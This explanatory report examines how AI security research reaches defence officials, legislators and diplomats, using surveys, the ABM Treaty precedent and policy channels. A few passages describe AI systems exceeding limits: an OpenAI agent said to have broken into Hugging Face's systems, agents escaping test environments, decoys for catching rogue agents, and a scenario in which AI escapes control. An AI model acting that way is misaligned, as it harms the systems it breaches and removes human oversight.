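# How AI research reaches defence and arms-control communities and shapes security policy

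## Who decides security policy on AI, and how can research affect it?

Researchers on AI and security study how artificial intelligence changes war, weapons, intelligence work and relations between rival states. They include computer scientists, political scientists, nuclear specialists and employees of AI companies. Their subjects range from the reliability of image recognition on a drone to the advice a language model gives in a simulated nuclear crisis. Much of the work is meant to persuade governments to test systems differently, keep people in charge of certain decisions, or accept limits together with their rivals.

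Limits of that kind are part of arms control, meaning agreements or mutual restraints between states that limit weapons or their use to reduce the risk or harm of war. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) take AI arms control to mean diplomatic frameworks that restrict military applications posing substantial risks to public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power.

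Officials, not researchers, decide security policy on AI. Their jobs differ a good deal, so a finding that one of them can use may be no help to another.

### The people who decide

Defence ministries and their military staffs decide what to buy, how to test it and under what orders a unit may use it. A staff officer choosing a drone that recognises vehicles from the air has a budget, a delivery date and a short list of suppliers. Evidence helps the officer if it shows how often those suppliers' systems fail, in what conditions, and what a fix would cost.

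Intelligence analysts write threat assessments, in which they judge what other states have built, what those states could do with it and what they probably intend, and state how confident they are in each judgement. They do not choose weapons or write rules. A finding that helps them judge whether, for example, a foreign navy's boast about an autonomous submarine is technically plausible is more useful to them than a general argument that AI is dangerous, which adds little to a threat assessment.

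Legislators make laws and control government spending. In the United States, their main instrument is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending; a separate appropriations bill provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and lists drone and counter-drone technology among its priorities. Members rely on committee staff to draft the text, and an aide working on the bill needs a clause of one or two sentences that requires a named office to do a specific thing by a specific date.

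The timing of a proposal matters as much as its wording. According to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), the committee finished its version of the bill on 4 June, and the full House was due to act by the July recess. A proposal that arrives after the committee vote has to be introduced as a floor amendment, go through the Senate, or wait for next year's bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which also affect who wants which findings. For example, a committee aide may want a test result that embarrasses a Pentagon programme office.

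Arms-control diplomats negotiate under instructions from their governments, sometimes in a Group of Governmental Experts, a UN body of state representatives that usually works by consensus. They need treaty definitions that cover the dangerous systems without forbidding things the signatories intend to keep. When they can't agree on limits, diplomats may settle for a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification or a hotline that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that military AI is at that stage now.

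Think tanks, which are organisations outside government that produce research and advice for policymakers, also try to influence these officials, as do advocacy and interest groups. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the chairmen and senior minority members of both armed services committees. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had sent Congress its own proposals for the same bill, and POGO (2026) reported on their status as the bill neared completion. Neither organisation has a vote, but both have staff whose job is to follow the bill, which few university laboratories have.

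Suppose a university team finds that a widely used image-recognition model mistakes ambulances for military trucks when there is snow on the ground. The staff officer wants to know whether the model in a shortlisted drone has the same fault, and what test would reveal it. The analyst wants to know whether a rival army relies on a similar model and might attack a hospital convoy by mistake. The aide wants a clause requiring winter tests before the Pentagon buys more than a handful of the drones. The diplomat wants wording about foreseeable conditions of use that both Washington and Moscow could accept. The published paper contains accuracy tables and a paragraph on future work, but it doesn't give any of them quite what they need.

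Scholars of policy have long described researchers and policymakers as "two communities" with different languages, values and rewards. According to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), researchers tend to add complexity and put off conclusions, while officials want a plain lesson they can act on. Researchers miss deadlines or rely on technical arguments that outsiders cannot follow, and officials seldom state their problems in terms that anyone could research. The metaphor is useful, but it does not explain which of these obstacles matters most.

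### What it means to use research

Even when officials understand a finding, "using" it can mean several things. The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who spent years studying what officials did with social science, identified seven meanings in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Later writers use shorter lists drawn from her publications, and three kinds of use recur in those lists.

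Instrumental use means applying research to a specific decision. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, which let inspectors check Soviet compliance.

Conceptual use changes how officials see a problem, often without anybody noticing. An official who has absorbed ten years of argument about accidental escalation may start to ask how every new weapon would behave in a crisis, without being able to name the paper that prompted the question. Weiss thought this was probably the most common kind of use. She wrote in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway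 contrasts this remark with the usual picture of a policymaker who reads a report and acts on it. People can also use research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum but is unaware of the evidence behind it.

Policymakers use research symbolically when they cite it to justify a decision they have already made, as when a ministry chooses a supplier and then quotes a favourable study in its budget request. The terms vary. Weiss wrote of tactical use, and some scholars reserve "symbolic" for collecting information with no intention of taking it seriously, sometimes just to delay action. Scientists complain about all of these practices, but the National Research Council is more forgiving, reasoning that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents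 find the evidence harder to ignore.

Instrumental influence is the easiest kind to claim credit for, but it is rare. Weiss judged that it "takes an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances for research to influence policy decisions directly". As a rough indication from outside defence, the National Research Council cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes accounted for less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Conceptual influence is more common, but the ideas that filter through to officials may be half-true or wrong, a result Weiss called "endarkenment".

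It is also hard to prove that a paper changed a policy, because the categories are hard to separate, observers cannot know what an official was thinking, and officials often cannot say which study influenced them.

### The precedent: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-known case of experts changing security policy dates from the Cold War and involved what political scientists call an epistemic community. Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a set of studies on knowledge and power, defined this as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for deciding which claims are valid, and a policy aim. This combination distinguishes it from a trade lobby, which has a policy aim but no shared tests, and from an academic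 discipline, which may have the tests but no policy aim.

Haas argued that governments turn to such expert networks when they are uncertain and need someone to explain how a thing works and what will happen if they act on it. Members who gain positions inside ministries can then make their view last. Haas held that the distribution of power among states still limits how far they follow the experts.

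One of the studies in the set, by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, deals with nuclear arms control. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, worked out how enemies might cooperate to avoid a war that neither wanted. They reasoned that peace would hold if each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. By this reasoning, defences were dangerous. If one country built anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads, the other's cheapest response was to add enough warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, both sides would also have a reason to strike first, because the attacker's defences might stop the other side's weakened retaliation.

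Leaders could not check the theorists' ideas against experience, because there had never been a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. According to Adler, this gave the theorists a chance to influence policy. Their ideas took hold in Washington, spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 ABM Treaty.

The ideas reached Moscow largely through the Pugwash conferences, meetings of scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. The first, in 1957, brought together 22 scientists. The businessman Cyrus Eaton funded it, and a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein inspired it. Arguing in detail was harder at large conferences, and Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, also credits a smaller US-Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash, whose leading American from 1962 was the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty.

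The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. *Arms Control Physics*, an article in the magazine *Physics Today*, credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites. The two governments reduced this to one in 1974, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

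It is hard to say how much of this the scientists caused. There is fairly good evidence that Americans changed the minds of Soviet scientists, but little evidence that those scientists then changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reviews the material that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista had assembled. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and the few others who made the decisions, but hardly any record survives of a scientist making the case to them.

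Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. They also wanted an agreement for its own sake, and if their advisers had already given up on missile defence, the treaty required them to sacrifice almost nothing. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, in which the scientists' concerns were crucial, but still counts the case as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. That conclusion seems too strong if the two explanations are about equally likely. Both are consistent with the account given by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records. It notes that Moscow had concluded that an ABM race was not in its interest, and accepted tight limits that Henry Kissinger had apparently expected it to refuse.

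The account also has gaps on the American side. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that President Nixon's reasons for the deal were largely to do with domestic politics and the Western alliance. The backlash against the Vietnam War had made it hard to get new nuclear programmes through Congress, and in August 1969 the Senate passed funding for Nixon's own ABM system by a single vote. By late 1970 the White House needed a breakthrough on something. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal, but he told Congress that it would reduce "the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear". This was the arms controllers' language, and his use of it is a fairly clear instance of symbolic use.

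Meanwhile the arms race shifted to areas that the agreements did not restrict, with more warheads per missile, a new submarine-launched missile and a new bomber. By 1985 Schelling himself was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks". The theory probably supplied the terms of the bargain, since a ban on defences makes little sense without it, but the record points more towards politics as the reason the two governments wanted a bargain.

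### What is different about AI

Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers are also an epistemic community and that they helped put autonomous weapons on the international agenda. He also reported doubts about whether experts on military AI are coherent enough to repeat what the ABM scientists did. The AI experts' position is harder than the ABM scientists' was in at least two ways.

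Governments built nuclear weapons, so the strategists of 1960 mainly had to persuade governments. Private companies lead the development of AI, so the firms that sell the most capable systems also hold much of the best evidence about them. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, warn that companies may undervalue national interests.

Company control gives researchers some leverage as employees. In April 2018 about 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But by 2026 Fujimoto and Benz could cite several partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

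Secrecy is the other obstacle. The public and many Google employees learned of the company's part in Maven only in March 2018. Outside researchers can usually test a commercial model, but they cannot test the version an armed force has built into a planning or targeting system, or examine the orders officers follow when they use it.

Nuclear forces were also secret, but satellites can photograph missile silos and warheads emit neutrons, so each side's experts could check claims against physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because methods for looking inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to give results that all experts would accept. A researcher may be right about a type of model but unable to show that the finding holds for the system an official is about to approve, and the official may know whether it does but not be free to say.

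## What do security officials read, and what do they believe about AI?

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project, a research group at the College of William & Mary, surveyed senior American officials in 2011, 2017 and 2022, mostly about how they use academic work. None of these surveys was about AI. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked a smaller and more specialised group what they believed about AI. All four surveys cover only the United States, so they are a poor guide to what officials in London or Beijing read or believe.

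### What officials read

For the first survey, the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch worked with TRIP to list the people who had held senior national security posts under the first President Bush, Bill Clinton and the second President Bush. They found contact details for 915. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two presidents, signed the invitation, and 234 people, about one in four, completed the survey. The average respondent was 59 years old and had spent 24 years in government (Avey and Desch, 2013, *2011 Policymaker Survey*).

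These officials liked research about particular places and events. Two thirds called area studies, the detailed study of a country or region, very useful to policymakers, and more than half said the same of case studies. Only 18 percent called statistical work very useful, and only 4 percent said so of formal models, which describe the choices of states or leaders mathematically. Formal models were the only method that a majority (59 percent) thought of little or no use. One respondent, asked to name useless research, wrote "most any quantitative study; virtually every article in APSR" (the *American Political Science Review*).

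Officials were less hostile to numbers than comments like that suggest. In the same survey, 71 percent rated quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful. In a later summary of their work, Avey and Desch also point out that officials made an exception for economics and opinion polling, where numbers can be used to answer questions an official might ask.

Avey and Desch also asked officials about whole disciplines. Only 15 percent found the arguments and evidence of the "natural, physical, biological, or computational sciences" very useful, compared with 70 percent for history and 69 percent for area studies. The officials answered more than a decade before defence ministries began considering language models, so opinion may well have changed since.

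Officials rated classified government reports and newspapers well above other sources of information. About 66 percent called classified government reports very important to their jobs, and 64 percent said the same of newspapers. Eighteen percent called academic books and articles very important, and another 56 percent called them somewhat important.

Avey and Desch did not ask how long a text should be. Their only evidence on length is one respondent's answer when asked about useless research: "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages." Another respondent wrote of not having time to read much at all. Two remarks from 234 people do not establish a page limit, but they fit what officials said about time in the next survey.

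Officials drew on research more often than their complaints suggest, but mostly as background. Forty-five percent of those Avey and Desch surveyed said they related the arguments of social science to their work at least a few times a week. Asked how they used it, 69 percent of those who answered said it gave them intellectual background, and 13 percent said it applied directly. This is close to Carol Weiss's view that conceptual use is common and instrumental use rare.

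Ninety-nine percent of respondents knew of mutual assured destruction, the theory behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and over half said it influenced their work, nearly forty years after the treaty. More of them had read about it in magazines and journals such as *Foreign Affairs* (69 percent) or in opinion pieces (65 percent) than in scholarly works (59 percent). By contrast, only 21 percent had heard of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's "expected utility" approach, which treats leaders as calculating costs and benefits.

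### What the later surveys change

TRIP put many of the same questions to a larger group between November 2017 and January 2018, and 625 people who had served under Clinton, George W. Bush or Obama answered (totals in TRIP 2018). The table shows the share of respondents in each survey who called each type of research very useful to policymakers.

| Type of research | 2011 survey | 2017 survey |
|---|---|---|
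| Area studies | 66% | 48% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 7% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

The share for quantitative analysis doubled, but TRIP had also changed whom it surveyed. TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys* explains that the 2011 survey covered only national security officials, while the later ones added people who worked on trade and development. Those officials handle economic data all the time and probably pushed the figure up. The combined totals therefore don't show whether security officials changed their minds about statistics.

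TRIP asked respondents what kept their colleagues from using academic work. Lack of time came first, with 56 percent calling it a very significant obstacle, followed by work that was too abstract (45 percent) or not timely (35 percent). Only 11 percent said this of work that was too quantitative, fewer than said it of jargon. So a paper full of accuracy tables may put officials off less than one that makes no practical point or comes out a year late.

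TRIP's list of sources also included think-tank reports, which Avey and Desch had left out. Forty-two percent of officials called them very important and another 53 percent somewhat important. Nineteen percent called scholarly journal articles very important, compared with 7 percent for academic books and 2 percent for social media. Classified reports and the press still ranked highest, at 70 and 63 percent. A researcher who publishes only in academic journals is therefore using one of the weaker channels, although almost half of officials rated journal articles somewhat important.

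Four in five respondents also thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic work "to provide external support for policy". That comes close to admitting symbolic use, though officials could also seek such support before making a decision. Slightly more respondents valued research for help with a new problem, and 90 percent valued it for an outside perspective.

The 2017 survey contained a small experiment on whether expert agreement sways officials. TRIP told each respondent that a certain share of international relations experts had concluded that some policy would benefit the United States, and asked whether this would make them more likely to support it. TRIP chose the share at random. When 52 percent of experts agreed, 27 percent of officials said yes. That rose to 56 percent of officials when 74 percent of experts agreed, and to 77 percent when 93 percent agreed. Each version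 went to about 185 people, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the question didn't name the policy or mention any cost or opposition, and officials were predicting their own reactions. Expert agreement would probably count for less in an argument over a real weapons programme.

Avey, Desch and colleagues (2021) used the 2017 survey in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* to revisit the supposed gap between scholars and government. They found that a majority of officials engage with scholarly ideas and seek out scholars' expertise when they make policy. These findings are more hopeful than those from 2011, but they too depend on officials' accounts of their own habits.

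Getting answers had become harder by 2022. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) sent the questionnaire to 3,579 people, and 291 (about 8 percent) answered at least one question. Half of the 291 had worked on security. Because so few people responded, the results may lean towards people who already get on with academics.

This time respondents chose up to three main sources of information about international affairs. Internet news came first (48 percent), then printed newspapers (43 percent) and colleagues or a wider professional network (36 percent). Twenty percent chose academic research. The list included neither classified nor think-tank reports, so these numbers do not show whether officials had come to value either less.

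The survey's finding about professional networks matters more for researchers than its ranking of newspapers, because it means that many officials learn from people they know. Some of those people are likely to be academics, since 38 percent of respondents had held a position at a university and 29 percent at a think tank or private foundation. Many people have belonged to both of the "two communities" of researchers and policymakers, at least at the senior level in Washington.

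The 2022 survey contains nothing about AI. It opened on 2 November, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents chose the most important foreign policy issues from a list that included cybersecurity, which a third of them picked, but not AI.

All three surveys also concentrate on senior people. *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015), an article on the political science site Good Authority co-written by one of TRIP's investigators, criticised the 2011 survey because its respondents were overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and fairly senior, whereas junior officials across the government often take up research too. The article proposed looking at what agencies ask for and pay for. Among 75 projects that the State Department offered to undergraduates, it found that 84 percent called for descriptive, historical or qualitative work and 12 percent for quantitative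 skills. That matches Avey and Desch's findings, but the department knew that students would do the work. The article also noted that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies seemed to want more data and more experiments from the research they funded through grants.

This objection is serious in the case of AI. A deputy assistant secretary may never open a technical paper but still depend on a staff member who reads several a week, and none of the surveys would show that.

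### Stories against expertise

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a 2023 paper by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports a field experiment on how politicians respond to messages about AI. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information, and a comparison group received more general material. Rather than survey the legislators about their habits, the researchers tracked whether they engaged with what the emails offered, for example by following a link. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the general material.

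State legislators are only a rough substitute for defence officials. They have to win elections, many have hardly any staff, and they divide their attention between AI and issues such as schools and roads. The result may apply to busy members of Congress and committee aides, but it probably applies less to intelligence analysts writing threat assessments. The experiment also measured interest rather than belief, and a legislator who clicks on a link may disagree with the content.

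### What AI specialists in the security community believe

IST ran its survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The survey had more than 70 questions, and IST offered participants $150. Eighty-seven percent of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, including retired generals, former under secretaries and senior staff of the National Security Council.

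The respondents are an impressive but atypical group. Ninety-three percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group behind a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, funded the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important and care about its risks.

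The report's foreword is less careful. In it, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error, but a thousand respondents from the same networks would still lean the same way. The results are best taken as the views of AI specialists inside the American security community, who are also the people most likely to read a new paper on the subject.

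These specialists worried most about what enemies might do with AI. When asked for the top three threats to US national security, 72 percent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security holes in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39 percent. When asked about military uses, 62 percent put AI speeding up operational decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of a list, but adversarial misuse led by too much for that to be the likely explanation.

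Respondents also expected AI to advance quickly. The median forecast for "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. The median for systems that significantly surpass humans in all domains was 2038, though twenty thought this would never happen.

Some respondents had trouble with the forecasting format. IST asked for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event, which should run from early to late. Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave at least one set of dates in the wrong order. Two had reversed them, and IST corrected those. For the other 17, it kept only the middle date. An error rate of roughly one in six is a reason not to rely on the exact years of the medians, though they still have some value.

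#### The chance of losing control

The median estimate in this survey was a 33 percent probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. This is the survey figure people are most likely to repeat, but it does not reflect a shared view. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends.

The 33 percent is not an estimate of the chance of disaster either. Only 26 percent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many respondents must therefore have understood AI outside human control to include something milder than catastrophe, perhaps an agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into a company's network. An author who quotes the 33 percent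 to an official should say which of these outcomes it covers, although the survey does not settle that.

Another striking result comes from a small number of respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges, and the 61 percent includes 16 percent who chose the same range for both answers. The other 45 percent placed the risk in a higher range than their limit. These figures don't support the heading in the report's appendix that "most experts" placed the risk above their threshold.

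The evidence for a general preference for caution is also weak. Thirty-two percent of respondents leaned towards safety over speed in AI development and 29 percent towards speed, a difference of three or four people, while 38 percent wanted a balance. Strong preferences favoured safety more clearly, with 12 percent strongly prioritising safety and 2 percent speed.

#### Nuclear weapons and arms control

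Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons. Ninety-six percent agreed that humans must make any decision to use them. Eighty-nine percent agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry orders to the forces.

Respondents were more divided over using AI inside NC3 without handing over control. Only the 42 who chose to answer the nuclear section, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, were asked about this. Half thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 21 percent were positive and the rest had neutral or mixed views. Their main fears were mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under time pressure. In written comments,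 they worried more about an accidental war than a deliberate attack. Several could imagine trusting a system whose steps an operator can trace, but not a language model. One complained that with language models "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", which nobody could do in the minutes before a launch decision.

The same 42 people mostly supported modest forms of arms control, with 72 percent in favour of confidence-building measures specific to AI in nuclear systems and 62 percent in favour of bans on particular uses. Among all respondents, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent were against. But they rated international coordination lowest among ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some who gave a qualified answer on arms control doubted that anyone could design or enforce an agreement. A diplomat with similar views would already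 think limits desirable and would want to know how to verify compliance.

#### Can the government test AI?

Many of the written comments were about the government's own weakness. Respondents described agencies that could not evaluate an AI system independently and had to take the vendor's word for what it could do. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Model testing and evaluation also came top when respondents rated safeguards against catastrophe. (The report gives its approval as 79 percent in one place and 74 percent in another.)

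Shanahan and Reiner treat the lack of testing capacity as a point of agreement. That may be right, but the evidence comes from optional written answers, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many people raised it. Tkeshelashvili's team used language models to help find the themes, and then members of the team read the full answers. If the complaint is as common as it sounds, outside researchers who can test models have a capacity that officials know they lack.

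The comments are also rare evidence about the people IST did not survey. Asked what the security community misunderstands about AI, respondents most often said it underestimates the speed of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought leaders overestimated what current systems could do in some areas and underestimated it in others. Specialists are prone to think their colleagues pay too little attention to their subject, but it would still be rash to assume that an ordinary programme manager or desk officer shares the timelines and fears the survey reports.

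Opinions may have shifted since IST stopped collecting answers. Shortly afterwards, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers made several similar disclosures within weeks.

Speakers at IST's launch event misstated some of the survey's findings. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the event. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although their median estimate of the probability was one in three. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, said that 70 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons, and that another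 33 percent expected it to within two to three years. In the report, 33 percent thought it already did and 37 percent expected it to within two to three years, for a total of 70 percent. Only 25 people answered that section, so about eight or nine of them chose "already".

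## By what routes does a finding travel from a paper to a decision?

Busy officials usually learn of a finding from a short memo, a magazine article, a hearing, a colleague's remark or a clause in a draft law, and seldom from the paper that first reported it. A finding can take days or years to reach them, depending on the route, and most routes leave out the caveats.

### Briefs and briefing books

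A policy brief is a short document that states a finding, its limits and what an official could do about it. If the research already exists, a think tank can write one within days of an event that makes officials want one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, worked this way in 2026. It published its experts' reactions to the main provisions of a White House executive order on AI when the order was issued. After the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, IAPS listed questions for Congress to ask the whole industry. When Washington and Beijing agreed to notify each other of AI incidents, IAPS recommended who should receive the notifications and proposed a standard template.

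IAPS also published a longer report that called for a US-Chinese dialogue on AI incidents and drew on the experience of a maritime agreement between the two countries' armed forces. The report appears to predate the governments' agreement. But hotlines between rivals are an old idea, so the similarity does not show that either government got the idea from a think tank.

Briefs are easiest to act on when they name an office that can accept or reject the proposal. One IAPS brief, for example, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, test language models on the routine job of classifying goods.

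*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet published by the Federation of American Scientists in May 2026, sets out three views of AI (hype, a normal technology, a path to superintelligence), breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and makes six recommendations. One is that government should track early-warning indicators of new capabilities, but a committee aide could not turn that into a clause because the booklet doesn't say who should do it or by when. More useful are its five questions for officials to ask anyone selling them a policy, including what evidence would change the person's mind and whether it will arrive in time to act on it. An official who remembers those questions is making conceptual use of the booklet.

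Most briefs go unread. IAPS, one of dozens of organisations publishing them, lists at least twenty recent titles, on subjects from chip smuggling to decoys for catching rogue agents.

### Specialist outlets and the press

War on the Rocks, *Arms Control Today* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publish articles by specialists for readers who work on security or follow it closely. War on the Rocks, where Field published an analysis of the latest defence bill, has the line "National security. For insiders. By insiders." The *Bulletin*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, is also meant for the general public. The natural readers of *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, are diplomats, congressional staff and campaigners.

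An online commentary can appear within a week or two of an event, while a magazine takes longer. A Senate committee finished its defence bill on 10 June 2026, and *Arms Control Today* covered the vote in its July/August issue. The extra time allowed the magazine to include detail that a daily paper would probably have left out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the bill gave new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office just as the Pentagon was proposing to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

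Specialist reports still need checking. The same article describes the committee as mandating a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary describes it as "permitting" one.

The TRIP surveys suggest that newspapers reach far more officials. A news story can also make a slow-moving proposal urgent, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the research behind it. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three measures limiting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment into the defence bill. The measures were still only candidates in November, when Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described a scandal that improved their chances.

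US officials had accused a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. News then broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with her. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The chip measures gained momentum after the revelations, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The scandal raised real questions about smuggling, but it gave lawmakers no new information about whether chip controls slow Chinese AI.

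### "AI 2027" and the vice president

Long scenarios sometimes reach political leaders without passing through a staff summary. "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known example. It tells a story, mostly month by month, in which an American company uses AI to automate its own research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race towards superintelligence. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the Americans slow down in time to regain control.

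In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

Two months later the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan supported research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks, but most of it was about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. Vance had made similar arguments in a speech in Paris in February, before the scenario came out. There is good evidence that a very senior official read the scenario, but hardly any that it changed what his government did. His answer to Douthat suggests that he took the race with China from it at least as much as the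 warning about control, though he already had reason to think about China.

The 2026 US-Chinese agreement on incident notification is closer to what worried Kokotajlo and his co-authors, but it followed several real incidents, which are a simpler explanation for it than the influence of "AI 2027". A more modest influence is easier to document. In an endnote to its booklet, the Federation of American Scientists cites "AI 2027" as one source for the view that AI may escape human control.

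### Testimony, commissioned studies and commissions

Congressional committees invite experts to testify. A witness usually submits a written statement beforehand, summarises it aloud in about five minutes and then takes questions. The statement enters the public record, where an aide can find it years later. Preparation takes a few weeks, and the audience is small but influential.

Committee staff choose the witnesses, often because they know what those witnesses will say, and members may already have made up their minds. Huang's appearance in December 2026 is an unusual example, since he came to answer accusations and not to explain research. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), support for tighter controls grew after Huang testified. Yet Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, had signed off on the chip measures before it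 began.

Governments can also commission a study, in which case at least one agency is already interested in the findings. In November 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a company of four people, for $250,000 to assess the security risks of advanced AI. The report came out in March 2024 with a disclaimer that it did not represent the department's views. It recommended making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, but neither the department nor Congress took up the proposal.

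Commissioned advice can also become outdated. In a January 2017 report on AI for the Pentagon, JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, recommended keeping defence spending on artificial general intelligence modest because the field was not advancing quickly. That was a fair description of the field in 2016, but less than nine years after the report, Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for such systems.

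Lawmakers still want this kind of advice. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections that change JASON's advisory role, write a Pentagon science and innovation board into law, and call for a study of the department's semiconductor needs.

An advisory commission is larger and more political. Congress creates the commission by law, and its members include former officials and company executives. It often drafts bill text to go with its recommendations, as the National Security Commission on AI did in 2021. The commission dissolves after two or three years of work, and its recommendations then need a sponsor in Congress or an organization outside government to take them up.

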